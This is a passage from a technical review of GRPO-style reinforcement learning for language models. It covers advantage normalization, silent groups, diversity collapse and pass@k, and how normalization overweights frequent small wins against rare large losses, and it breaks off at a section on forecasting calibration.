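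Yang's team also derived results for correct and wrong answers separately. On average, correct answers to hard questions receive too little credit, and wrong answers to easy questions receive too small a penalty. For $G = 8$ and $p = 0.1$, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.9 but gets 0.79 on average. For the same $G$ and $p = 0.9$, a wrong answer should get −0.9 but gets −0.79 on average.

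The theorem in Yang and colleagues' paper is less alarming than the title suggests. The current version states that the estimator is unbiased over all groups and that the result concerns only groups whose answers don't all receive the same reward. For correct answers to hard questions, the shortfall is the familiar uniform shrinkage from including an answer in its own average, which at $p = 0.1$ multiplies 0.9 by 7/8 to give about 0.79. The distortion is larger for wrong answers, which get −0.17 instead of −0.1 because the groups in which they would have received zero are excluded.

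None of this turns the average update in the wrong direction. Write $a(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$ for the chance that a group is not silent. Silent groups contribute zero, so the remaining groups must supply the whole average, and the mean update from one of them is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{a(p)} .$$

This still points along the gradient of the success rate. Only its length depends on $a(p)$.

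Their correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy across batches. It measures each question's difficulty relative to that estimate, then strengthens the advantages on hard questions and weakens those on easy ones. Yang's team reports consistent gains on five mathematical benchmarks when HA-DW is added to GRPO and its variants, and compares the benefit to that of sampling more answers per question. The average update had no bias to remove, so the gain more likely comes from the extra weight on hard questions, which changes the objective.

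### Discarding silent groups, and redrawing them

Many trainers discard silent groups and generate others to fill the batch. Whether this changes the objective depends on where the replacements come from.

Suppose the trainer replaces a silent group with a group for a fresh prompt. A prompt then enters the batch with probability proportional to $a(p)$, and its average update once there is proportional to $\nabla_\theta\, p / a(p)$. The two factors cancel. Apart from the constant $(G-1)/G$, the average update over the training set is

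$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[a(p_x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_x / a(p_x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x[a(p_x)]} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x[p_x]}{\mathbb{E}_x[a(p_x)]} .$$

The denominator is the share of groups that are not silent, a single number for the whole set. On Big-Math, where that share is 56%, dividing by it makes each step 1.8 times as long and changes nothing else. The same cancellation occurs with normalized advantages, so their objective remains curved.

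If the trainer keeps drawing new groups for the same prompt until one has mixed results, every prompt enters the batch. Nothing then cancels the factor $1/a(p)$, so it becomes the prompt's weight. The policy must also generate an average of $1/a(p)$ groups for each prompt.

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight is silent | Weight after redrawing the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.01 |
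| 0.2 or 0.8 | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43.0% | 1.76 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66.3% | 2.97 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92.3% | 12.9 |

Redrawing thus makes a mean-centered method give extra weight to questions with very low or very high success rates, which it did not do before, and the effect is stronger than under the arcsine objective. Near $p = 0$ the weight approaches $1/(8p)$, which is proportional to the slope of $\log p$. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, a question solved 1% of the time gets 18 times the weight of one solved half the time. Any implementation needs a limit on redraws, because a question the policy never solves would otherwise be redrawn forever.

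Descriptions of published methods do not always separate the two procedures. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, popularized discarding under the name "dynamic sampling". Bay and Yearick describe it as discarding prompts and replacing them, which leaves the objective unchanged. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Moving Frontier*, describe it as generating responses until both a success and a failure have appeared, which would change the objective. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 prompts, the version that resampled silent groups improved fastest on the hardest quarter of prompts, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples, mostly on very easy and very hard prompts.

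Some methods deliberately sample additional answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes most groups with identical rewards, which give no training signal, to sampling too few answers. On a set of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 26.5% correctly at the first attempt but solved 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. One version of the method keeps sampling a prompt until it has collected a set number of correct answers. Another estimates each prompt's success rate $p$ from earlier training and samples more answers where it is low. Both versions explicitly optimize a different objective, such as the average of $\log p$. The paper reports convergence up to twice as fast as GRPO's for the same total number of generated answers.

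### How common answers crowd out rare ones

Variety can shrink even if no group is ever silent. Take a policy that stores a separate score $z_y$ for each possible answer and converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$. The exact gradient of the success rate is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_y} = \pi_y\,(r_y - p) .$$

All correct answers have the same advantage, $1 - p$, but the factor $\pi_y$ makes the scores of common answers grow faster. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) derive the same dependence on probability for individual tokens in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*.

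For example, suppose one correct answer has probability 40%, another has 4%, and the remaining 56% is spread thinly over many wrong answers. The success rate is 0.44. A small step raises the first answer's score by $0.4 \times 0.56 = 0.224$ units and the second's by 0.0224. Because probabilities must sum to one, the softmax subtracts the probability-weighted average increase, about 0.09, from both. The common answer therefore gains probability, while the rare one loses it even though it is correct and has a positive advantage.

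This calculation uses the exact gradient of average reward, with no division by $\sigma$ and no sampling noise. So a risk-neutral rule can reduce variety, and dividing by $\sigma$ would not prevent that reduction.

Sampling adds another effect, which Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate. Let $\tau$ be the probability of some rare set of correct answers. The chance that a group has mixed results but contains none of them is

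$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G .$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this probability is 45% for groups of two, 71% for four, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare answers. Groups of intermediate size, which most trainers use, are the most likely to change the policy without including any rare answers.

A language model shares its parameters across all answers, so neither calculation is enough to predict what happens in practice. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. They sampled 32 attempts per theorem and ranked them by their probability under the original model. GRPO usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were originally most likely, but almost never raised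 that of the rarest. The rare proofs had all been sampled and rewarded, so a failure to find them cannot explain this difference. The researchers note that GRPO's loss does not itself favor likely proofs, and they suspect that the optimizer causes the bias.

### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

The usual measure of what a model can solve in several attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a single question, if samples are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

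Pass@k is an imperfect measure of variety. On one question it depends only on $p$, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, so a model can replace five correct methods with one without lowering its pass@k, as long as $p$ doesn't fall. When a benchmark's pass@k drops, the model must have become less likely to solve some of the questions. Plyusov's team showed that pass@k could fall even on mazes with exactly one correct path each, where there were no alternative solutions to lose.

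Such drops are common. In the Lean experiment, GRPO clearly improved pass@1 through pass@16, but at large $k$ the trained model did worse than the original on held-out theorems. He's team then reduced the reward for correct proofs by up to a quarter, cutting it most for the most likely ones. Pass@k improved at large $k$, but pass@1 and pass@2 fell slightly. During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the modified version 8,023. A run that instead took two optimization passes over each batch solved 8,008. Both modified runs also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which the team found helpful but not enough on its own.

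Plyusov and colleagues varied the group size while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The figures are averages over six mathematical benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
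| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

The dip at eight matches the shape of their formula, though the formula cannot predict where the dip falls. F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by $(1-\mu)^\gamma$, where $\mu$ is the share of correct answers and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5, so it weakens updates on questions the policy already solves. It raised average pass@256 on mathematics in all nine combinations of model and algorithm tested. But simply lowering GRPO's learning rate also raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2%. Most of the improvement in this setting may therefore come from smaller updates overall, and only about one percentage point from choosing which questions get weaker updates.

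*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) offers an account of when the narrowing happens. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model against an automatic checker. A question solved once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, which already puts pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further training on that question can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can still harm performance on other questions. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

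The narrowing also occurs without group statistics, so normalization is unlikely to be its main cause. In the same experiments, plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 ended 9.8 points below the untrained model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench and 8.5 points below it on MinervaMath. On MATH-500, it lost 4.2 points, while GRPO lost 3.2.

The group baseline does, however, remove one kind of update that would counteract it. Yuan and colleagues tried training only on questions with no correct answer in eight attempts, giving every answer a reward of −1. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the harder benchmarks. A short calculation suggests why. At the first update after sampling, the average summed update from such groups is

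$$-\,\nabla_\theta\,(1-p)^8 = \nabla_\theta\big[1 - (1-p)^8\big],$$

which is the gradient of pass@8. Under a group-relative advantage the same groups are silent and contribute nothing.

Yuan's team built a method on this finding, Bayesian Boundary Gating. It uses the number of successes on a question to estimate how much the question could still add to pass@k, and skips questions that could add little. With this method, pass@256 matched or exceeded the untrained model's on all four benchmarks, but pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, below GRPO's 39.6%. Stopping an existing method after 5 epochs instead of 20 recovered part of the loss without extra computation. All these runs used one training set and models of about seven billion parameters.

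A lower average does not show whether training also adds abilities. Yuan's team tracked questions that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. A noticeable fraction became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other questions stopped being solvable. Failing 256 times does not prove that a question was out of reach, since a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail that many times in a row 77% of the time.

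*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training without outside exploration only reweights solutions the original model could already produce. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how much reweighting can do. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, its chance of completing all 20 is about 0.004%, and pass@256 is 1%. Practice on easier problems that raises the success rate on each step to 80% lifts pass@256 to 95%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

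These positions are compatible once "new" is defined consistently, and the experiments show both gains and losses. The 2025 paper by Yao's team suggests that early training may concentrate on answers already known to work, while longer training can later make rare, better ones more likely. In the 20-epoch runs by Yuan's team, however, gains came early and losses accumulated, so longer training does not reliably prevent the losses.

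### When the reward itself asks for variety

A trainer can also reward variety directly, with a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group. This breaks the assumption that an answer does not affect the other answers' rewards, which the argument for a neutral group baseline relies on. An unusual answer raises the other answers' bonuses, which raises its own baseline and so lowers its advantage.

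Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyzed a group of two answers in which each answer's reward is its quality plus a bonus for the distance between them. Both answers get the same bonus, so it cancels when the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward. Two different but equally good answers therefore each receive an advantage of zero, as do two copies of one good answer, however large the bonus.

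For larger groups, let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward an answer can expect for itself and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward the rest of the group can expect when it is present. Raising the group's average reward requires following $\text{own} + \text{ext}$. RLOO and the mean-centered advantage follow

$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y) .$$

A bonus for pairwise distance enters both terms equally, so it should count twice, but it counts only $1 - 1/(G-1)$ times. Its effective weight is therefore $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of the intended weight, which is 0 for two answers, 1/3 for four, 3/7 for eight, and always less than 1/2. Each answer is scored relative to the rest of its group, although the bonus was meant to make the answers complement one another.

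If the bonus is simply added to the reward, multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four, or by 7/3 in groups of eight, restores the intended objective. No multiplier does so in groups of two, or when the reward multiplies quality by distance. Gao's team proposes Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with $G$ times the change in the group's mean reward from including that answer. For pairwise bonuses, this requires no extra calls to a reward model.

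They tested it on Qwen3.5-9B. In the first task, the model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country and was rewarded for answers that matched that country's real distribution of opinion. The second task, NoveltyBench, counts how many of ten answers to an open-ended prompt are distinct. Here GRPO means the mean-centered version.

| | Squared error from human opinion | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
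|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.197 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.491 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.081 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.179 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.077 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

With groups of two, GRPO collapsed onto the majority opinion and ended further from the human answers than before training. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference (the error was 0.508), so subtracting the mean caused the collapse here. On NoveltyBench, GRPO collapsed faster when the diversity bonus was larger. Asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. However, the quality of a single Team-GRPO answer was about half a point lower than under GRPO with groups of two, and the gap was somewhat smaller with groups of eight.

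## Rewards of unequal size: long shots and rare disasters

When rewards are right-or-wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the direction of a question's average update. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing training problems, shows that the direction can change when rewards take three values. Normalization can then reinforce the answer with the lower expected reward.

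### With two answers, only the winner counts

In a group of two, the mean reward is $(r_1 + r_2)/2$, and each reward lies half the difference away from it. The standard deviation is therefore $|r_1 - r_2|/2$, and the normalized advantage of the first answer is

$$A_1 = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)/2}{|r_1 - r_2|/2} = \text{sign}(r_1 - r_2).$$

The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by a hundredth of a point or by a million. If the rewards are equal, both get zero. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.71 instead.)

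When rewards depend on chance, an answer's expected advantage against another answer is its probability of scoring higher minus its probability of scoring lower. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive this rule in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* and point out that it matches methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, where a judge states only which of two answers is better.

Two lotteries show what the rule does when stakes are unequal. Each is compared with a safe answer that always earns 0.5. The lottery figures in this section are original calculations from the formulas, not published results.

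- A *long shot* earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its mean reward is 1.0, twice that of the safe answer.
- A *disaster-prone* answer earns 0.6 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 100. Its mean reward is $0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.406$.

Suppose the group consists of one lottery answer and one safe answer.

| Lottery answer | Mean reward | Chance of beating 0.5 | Expected RLOO advantage | Expected normalized advantage |
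|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1.0 | 10% | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Disaster-prone | −0.406 | 99% | −0.906 | +0.98 |

RLOO ranks both lotteries correctly on average, and the normalized advantage ranks both wrongly. The last column would not change if the loss were 100 million instead of 100.

The rule favors whichever option wins more often, so it undervalues options with a rare large gain and overvalues options with a rare large loss. Neither "risk-averse" nor "risk-seeking" describes this behavior well, because rejecting the long shot looks cautious and accepting the disaster-prone answer looks reckless. Ranking options by mean reward minus $\lambda$ times the variance cannot reproduce both choices with any single $\lambda$, since rejecting the long shot requires $\lambda$ above 0.056 and accepting the disaster-prone answer requires a negative $\lambda$.

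A preference for winning more often may not rank answers consistently. Suppose three answers each earn one of three rewards with equal chance, where A earns 2, 4 or 9, B earns 1, 6 or 8, and C earns 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, so RLOO does not favor any of them on average. But A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings of their rewards, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. With advantage normalization in groups of two, training pushes a policy that mostly gives one of these answers toward the answer that beats it more often than not.

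Vojnovic and Yun also work out where such training ends when it includes GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model. They ignore clipping and look for policies that a further round of training would leave unchanged. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and let $\gamma$ be the favored answer's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. With penalty strength $\beta$, the final policy gives the favored answer a probability of at least $1 - \beta/\gamma$, provided the reference model gives it any probability at all. They mention 0.04 as the default $\beta$ in a widely used Hugging Face training library. At that setting, the disaster-prone answer, with $\gamma = 0.98$, ends with a probability of at least 95.9%, and the long shot ends with at most 5%. The penalty would have to be far stronger to prevent either outcome.

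Normalization can change the direction of the update even when each action's reward is fixed. In the counterexample by Yang, Du and colleagues, a policy chooses with equal probability among three actions with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and stores a separate score for each action. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the three scores is $(-4, -1, 5)/9$. In groups of two, the average normalized update is $(-2, 0, 2)/9$. The middle action's score should fall because its reward is below the average of 4/3. Under normalization, the score does not change on average, because the updates from pairings with the lower-reward action and the higher-reward action cancel. Raising the top reward from 3 to 300 would multiply the true gradient on the middle action about 300-fold without changing the normalized update.

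Groups of two are a practical option as well as a convenient special case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that "It Takes Two" found GRPO with two answers per prompt matches or exceeds GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. Normalizing a pair keeps only the sign of the reward difference, which loses nothing when every answer is either right or wrong. But a trainer who adopted pairs because of these benchmark results and then switched to rewards measured in money or damage would lose the information about how much is at stake.

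### A ceiling on every advantage

In larger groups the size of a reward has some influence, but a limited one. Normalized advantages always sum to zero, and unless the group is silent their squares sum to $G$. Suppose one answer has advantage $A$. The other $G-1$ advantages must sum to $-A$, and their squares are smallest when they share that total equally, which makes them add up to $A^2/(G-1)$. Hence

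$$A^2 + \frac{A^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |A| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The advantage can be at most 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of 16. The same limits apply to negative advantages, so no loss, however large, can produce an advantage below −2.65 in a group of eight.

A single answer that differs from an otherwise uniform group always hits the ceiling. If seven answers earn 0.5 and the eighth earns $0.5 + \Delta$, the mean rises by $\Delta/8$ and the standard deviation is $|\Delta|\sqrt{7}/8$. The odd answer's advantage is therefore

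$$\frac{7\Delta/8}{|\Delta|\sqrt{7}/8} = \text{sign}(\Delta)\sqrt{7} .$$

An answer that earns 0.6 gets an advantage of +2.65, and one that loses 100 gets −2.65, so relative to a reward of 0.5, a gain of 0.1 counts as much as a loss of 100.5.

This matters most for a policy that has already learned to prefer the safe answer. Such a policy rarely gives the disaster-prone answer, so that answer is usually alone in its group when it appears. Its expected advantage is then $0.99 \times 2.65 - 0.01 \times 2.65 = +2.59$, and training makes it more likely again. A long shot that is alone in its group has an expected advantage of −2.12, so a policy that rarely tries it learns to try it even less.

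The same pressure exists when the policy gives both answers equally often. Suppose that each of eight answers is the safe one with probability 0.5 and the disaster-prone one otherwise, and that each disaster-prone answer has an independent 1% chance of disaster. Over the 45 possible combinations of rewards in a group, the expected normalized advantage is +0.88 for the disaster-prone answer and −0.88 for the safe one. Under RLOO, the figures are −0.45 and +0.45. In the same setup, the long shot has an expected normalized advantage of −0.51, compared with +0.25 under RLOO.

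Two kinds of group contribute to the +0.88. About 96% of groups contain no disaster, so their rewards are all 0.5 or 0.6. When such a group is evenly split, the standard deviation is 0.05, and dividing by it multiplies the 0.1 difference by 20, giving advantages of +1 and −1. In a group with one disaster, the standard deviation is about 33. Dividing by it shrinks the enormous loss to an advantage of −2.65 for the failed answer, while every other answer gets about +0.38.

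Division by 33 also shrinks the differences among the other seven answers, so an answer worth 0.6 and one worth 0.5 have advantages only 0.003 apart. All seven receive credit for avoiding the disaster, including any that took the same risk and were lucky. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that as one reward grows without limit in either direction, the magnitude of its advantage approaches the ceiling and the differences among the other advantages vanish.

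Li's team measured this masking on reward-model scores for answers by Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter language model. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers and shifted one score per group by 18.6 points, more than a hundred times the typical spread within a group. The other answers kept a median of 3.6% of their original contrast in advantage, compared with 14.5% when the shift was 4.7 points. The team added these extreme scores artificially and did not train a model on them. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic at realistic spreads but does not show how often such outliers occur.

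Other rewards in a group, even modest ones, can change how strongly training separates two answers. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the example of two answers that earn 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only answers in the group, their normalized advantages differ by 2.0. Adding two answers that earn 0.3 and −0.2 reduces that difference to about 0.9. With mean-centering alone, the difference is 0.4 in both groups.

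### When larger groups help

Generating more answers per prompt can correct the ranking if chance affects each answer separately. The table continues the example in which the policy gives the safe answer and the disaster-prone answer equally often. The last two columns show the expected normalized advantage of the disaster-prone answer, first when outcomes are independent and then when all disaster-prone answers in the group share one outcome.

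| Group size | Groups with a disaster, if independent | Independent outcomes | Shared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| 8 | 3.9% | +0.88 | +0.91 |
| 64 | 27% | +0.68 | +0.97 |
| 256 | 72% | +0.22 | +0.98 |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | −0.06 | +0.98 |

RLOO's value is −0.45 in every row and in both cases.

With independent outcomes, the observed standard deviation approaches that of the policy's whole reward distribution, about 7.1, as the group grows. Normalization then divides every group's rewards by nearly the same number, which a change in the learning rate can offset, and the expected advantage approaches $-0.453/7.1 = -0.064$. This limit has the correct sign, but although one answer in 200 is a disaster, the expected advantage turns negative only between 550 and 600 answers per group. Below that size, groups without a disaster push the policy toward the risky answer at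 almost full strength. They outweigh the groups with a disaster, where dividing by a large standard deviation weakens the push the other way. Going from two answers to eight makes the problem worse, because a larger group is more likely to include both kinds of answer.

A smaller group is enough for the long shot because it pays off in one answer out of 20. Training still discourages it with 32 answers per group but encourages it with 64. Groups of 64, as in DeepSeekMath, are therefore large enough for an event that affects one answer in 20, but not for one that affects one in 200.

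The required group size also depends on the policy. If training moved the policy toward the safe answer until it gave the disaster-prone one 10% of the time, only one answer in 1,000 would be a disaster, and groups would have to be correspondingly larger. Adding more prompts to the batch would not solve the problem, because the software normalizes each group before averaging. The extra groups would reduce the noise around an average that points in the wrong direction. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch comes closer to using a very large group.

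GRPO can push the policy in the right direction on a prompt and still give that prompt little weight. Vojnovic and Yun show that with very large groups, GRPO follows expected reward divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the policy's rewards. In the example $\sigma$ is 7.1, while for a mathematics question that the policy answers correctly half the time it is 0.5. A given gain in average reward therefore counts about a fourteenth as much on the prompt with the dangerous option. The division also in effect multiplies the reference-model penalty by $\sigma$. This weakens the penalty when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but in the example it makes the penalty about seven times stronger, so a model that starts out giving the dangerous answer is held closer to its old behavior.

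Enlarging the group does not remove the preference for risk when all the risky responses share one outcome. For example, a trainer might score a group of investment plans against the same day's prices, so that the risky plans either all earn 0.6 or all lose 100. Because each group has only two reward levels, normalization gives a good day and a bad day the same weight. There are 99 good days for each bad one, so the expected advantage of the risky plans approaches +0.98 as the group grows.

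The pattern extends to bets of different sizes. If plan $i$ stakes an amount $b_i$ on a shared return $X$, its reward is $b_i X$ and its normalized advantage is

$$A_i = \text{sign}(X)\,\frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b},$$

where $\bar b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the stakes in the group. The size of $X$ cancels. Training therefore favors larger stakes whenever $X$ is positive more often than negative, even if the average return is a loss. The mean-centered advantage, $X(b_i - \bar b)$, keeps the size of the return and favors larger stakes only if its average is positive.

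A shared outcome can also give every answer in the group the same reward. Subtracting the mean then removes that reward, with or without division by the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO cannot respond to such a reward even if the answers jointly caused it, as when a trainer credits every answer in the group because one of them solved the problem.

In this analysis, shared outcomes have the most direct evidence from language models. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast uncertain yes-or-no events and found that normalization made the forecasts overconfident, while RLOO did not.

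### Tasks with different stakes

Normalization can also distort training across tasks that involve no chance. In *GRPO's Main Flaw*, Cesista (2025) gives the example of seven attempts at a task that earn rewards of −1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The nonzero advantages are ±1.08, and they stay the same if every reward is multiplied by five. Cesista argues that this is harmless when the only reward is a checker's verdict at the end, but that it discards useful information when an agent must complete several tasks in one run, because a very high or very low total means the agent was consistently right or wrong. In his tests of several methods, GRPO seemed to do slightly worse than versions without normalization, though he gives no figures.

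He cites a larger experiment in support. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) introduced LOOP, which combines the leave-one-out baseline with PPO's clipped update, and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent writes code to carry out a user's request. According to *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), the reward was the fraction of a task's tests that the result passed, so it could take many values between 0 and 1. With six attempts per task, LOOP completed 71.3% of test tasks, compared with 61.9% for a version that also divided by the standard deviation.

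LOOP's developers suggest that dividing by the standard deviation favors groups in which it is low. If some of six attempts pass 80% of the tests and the rest pass 90%, normalization gives them the same advantages as if the scores had been 0% and 100%. Much of the training then depends on small differences between attempts that were about equally good. This explanation fits the result but is not the only possible one, because dividing by a number below one also makes the average update larger, which can itself make training less stable. The experiment is good evidence that normalization can hurt an agent trained with graded rewards, but it provides no evidence about rare disasters because its rewards were limited to the range from 0 to 1.

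Losing the size of a reward is a defect only if the size meant something. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and *GOPO* (2026) argues that they are therefore better at judging which answer is preferable than by how much. GOPO replaces the scores with ranks, which discards more information about magnitude than GRPO does. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained to summarize posts, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 250, before GRPO did. Its summaries from that point won 52% of comparisons with those of the finished GRPO model, which is close to an even split, so the gain is mainly in speed. Ignoring the distances between scores does little harm when they come from a reward model, because a point on its scale has no fixed value, but it matters more when rewards measure losses that do have one, such as lost money or deleted files.

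Li's team similarly assume that an extreme reward is probably a scoring error. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, uses an estimate of the group's typical reward that a single outlier hardly affects, and limits each reward's measured distance from that estimate. In the test with the 18.6-point shift, the other answers kept 52% of their contrast instead of 3.6%. But the method would also limit the influence of a genuine loss of 100, because the formula cannot distinguish a faulty score from a real catastrophe.

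The training results provide little evidence about either case. RoVR-GSPO had a higher average accuracy than its baseline, a variant of GRPO called GSPO, in all 20 combinations of model, reward and mathematics benchmark. But it changes how token probabilities are calculated as well as the advantages. With Qwen3-4B-Base and the reward model, changing only the advantages raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.0 point, compared with 4.0 for the full method. Most of that point came from AIME 2025, a 30-question competition on which the improvement amounted to one more correct answer.

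*DeepSeekMath Meets Order Book* (2026) used GRPO to train a stock-trading policy, not a language model, on profits and losses. It suggests that comparing episodes within a group may reduce the influence of unusually good or bad ones, a possible advantage in noisy markets. That may be right if extreme days are mostly noise, but if the strategy itself creates a small chance of ruin, it would reduce the influence of the most informative day in the data.

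The closest test on a language model comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared the predicted endpoint of training with the actual one. They had Qwen3.5-9B choose one of four options by letter, which let them read its exact probabilities. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for answering differently from the rest of the group. With normalized advantages and groups of four and eight, each option's probability ended within 0.01 of the predicted value. The algebra of normalized advantages can thus predict what a large model learns when rewards differ in size. However, Gao and colleagues used fixed qualities, and the same test has yet to be run on long shots and disaster-prone answers. For independent lotteries, only the algebra supports the claim that normalization favors frequent small wins over rare large losses.

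Some developers already handle catastrophic outcomes separately. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of cooperating agents, uses group-relative advantages for most environments but a different formula where the goal is to accumulate wealth, to make the agents more averse to ruin. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents to act as caregivers, replaces the advantage of any attempt that violates a safety rule with a fixed negative value, $-\lambda$, so a good score elsewhere in the attempt cannot make up for the violation.

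That replacement affects only the attempts in which the violation occurred. An agent that takes a 1% risk still receives its full advantage in about 99 out of 100 attempts. If that advantage is +1, the penalty $\lambda$ must exceed 99 before training discourages the risk on average. A fixed penalty can restore the stakes that normalization removes, but only if the trainer accounts for the probability of the disaster when setting it.

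## Forecasting gene experiments: how normalization produced overconfidence

An overconfident forecast has the same pattern of rewards as the disaster-prone answer. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 99% usually scores slightly better than one of 70%, but sometimes scores much worse. In experiments on yes-or-no events, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO pushed the stated probabilities toward 0 and 1, while RLOO, PPO, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation produced forecasts close to the true frequencies.

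### Scoring a probability

One outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so the reward has to make honest forecasts pay best on average. Let $c$ be the true chance of a "yes" and $f$ the model's forecast. Bereket and Leskovec rewarded the log-likelihood of what happened, which is $\log f$ after a "yes" and $\log(1-f)$ after a "no". The expected reward and its slope are

$$c\log f + (1-c)\log(1-f), \qquad \frac{c}{f} - \frac{1-c}{1-f} = \frac{c-f}{f(1-f)} .$$

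The slope is positive below $f = c$ and negative above it, so a model earns the most by stating the true chance.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast earns more on average than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast earns less. The logarithmic and Brier scores are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and trainers multiply it by −1 to use it as a reward. The Brier reward never falls below −1, while the logarithmic reward has no lower limit. Bereket and Leskovec allowed only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so the lowest possible logarithmic reward was $\log 0.01 \approx -4.6$.

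Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share of "yes" outcomes in bin } b - \text{average forecast in bin } b\,\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$. If all the forecasts are 90% and the events happen 70% of the time, the ECE is 0.2.

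A forecaster can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that always forecasts the overall frequency of "yes" has an ECE near zero but cannot distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Bereket and Leskovec therefore also measured accuracy, counting a forecast above one half as a "yes", and the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half.

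### A test with known probabilities

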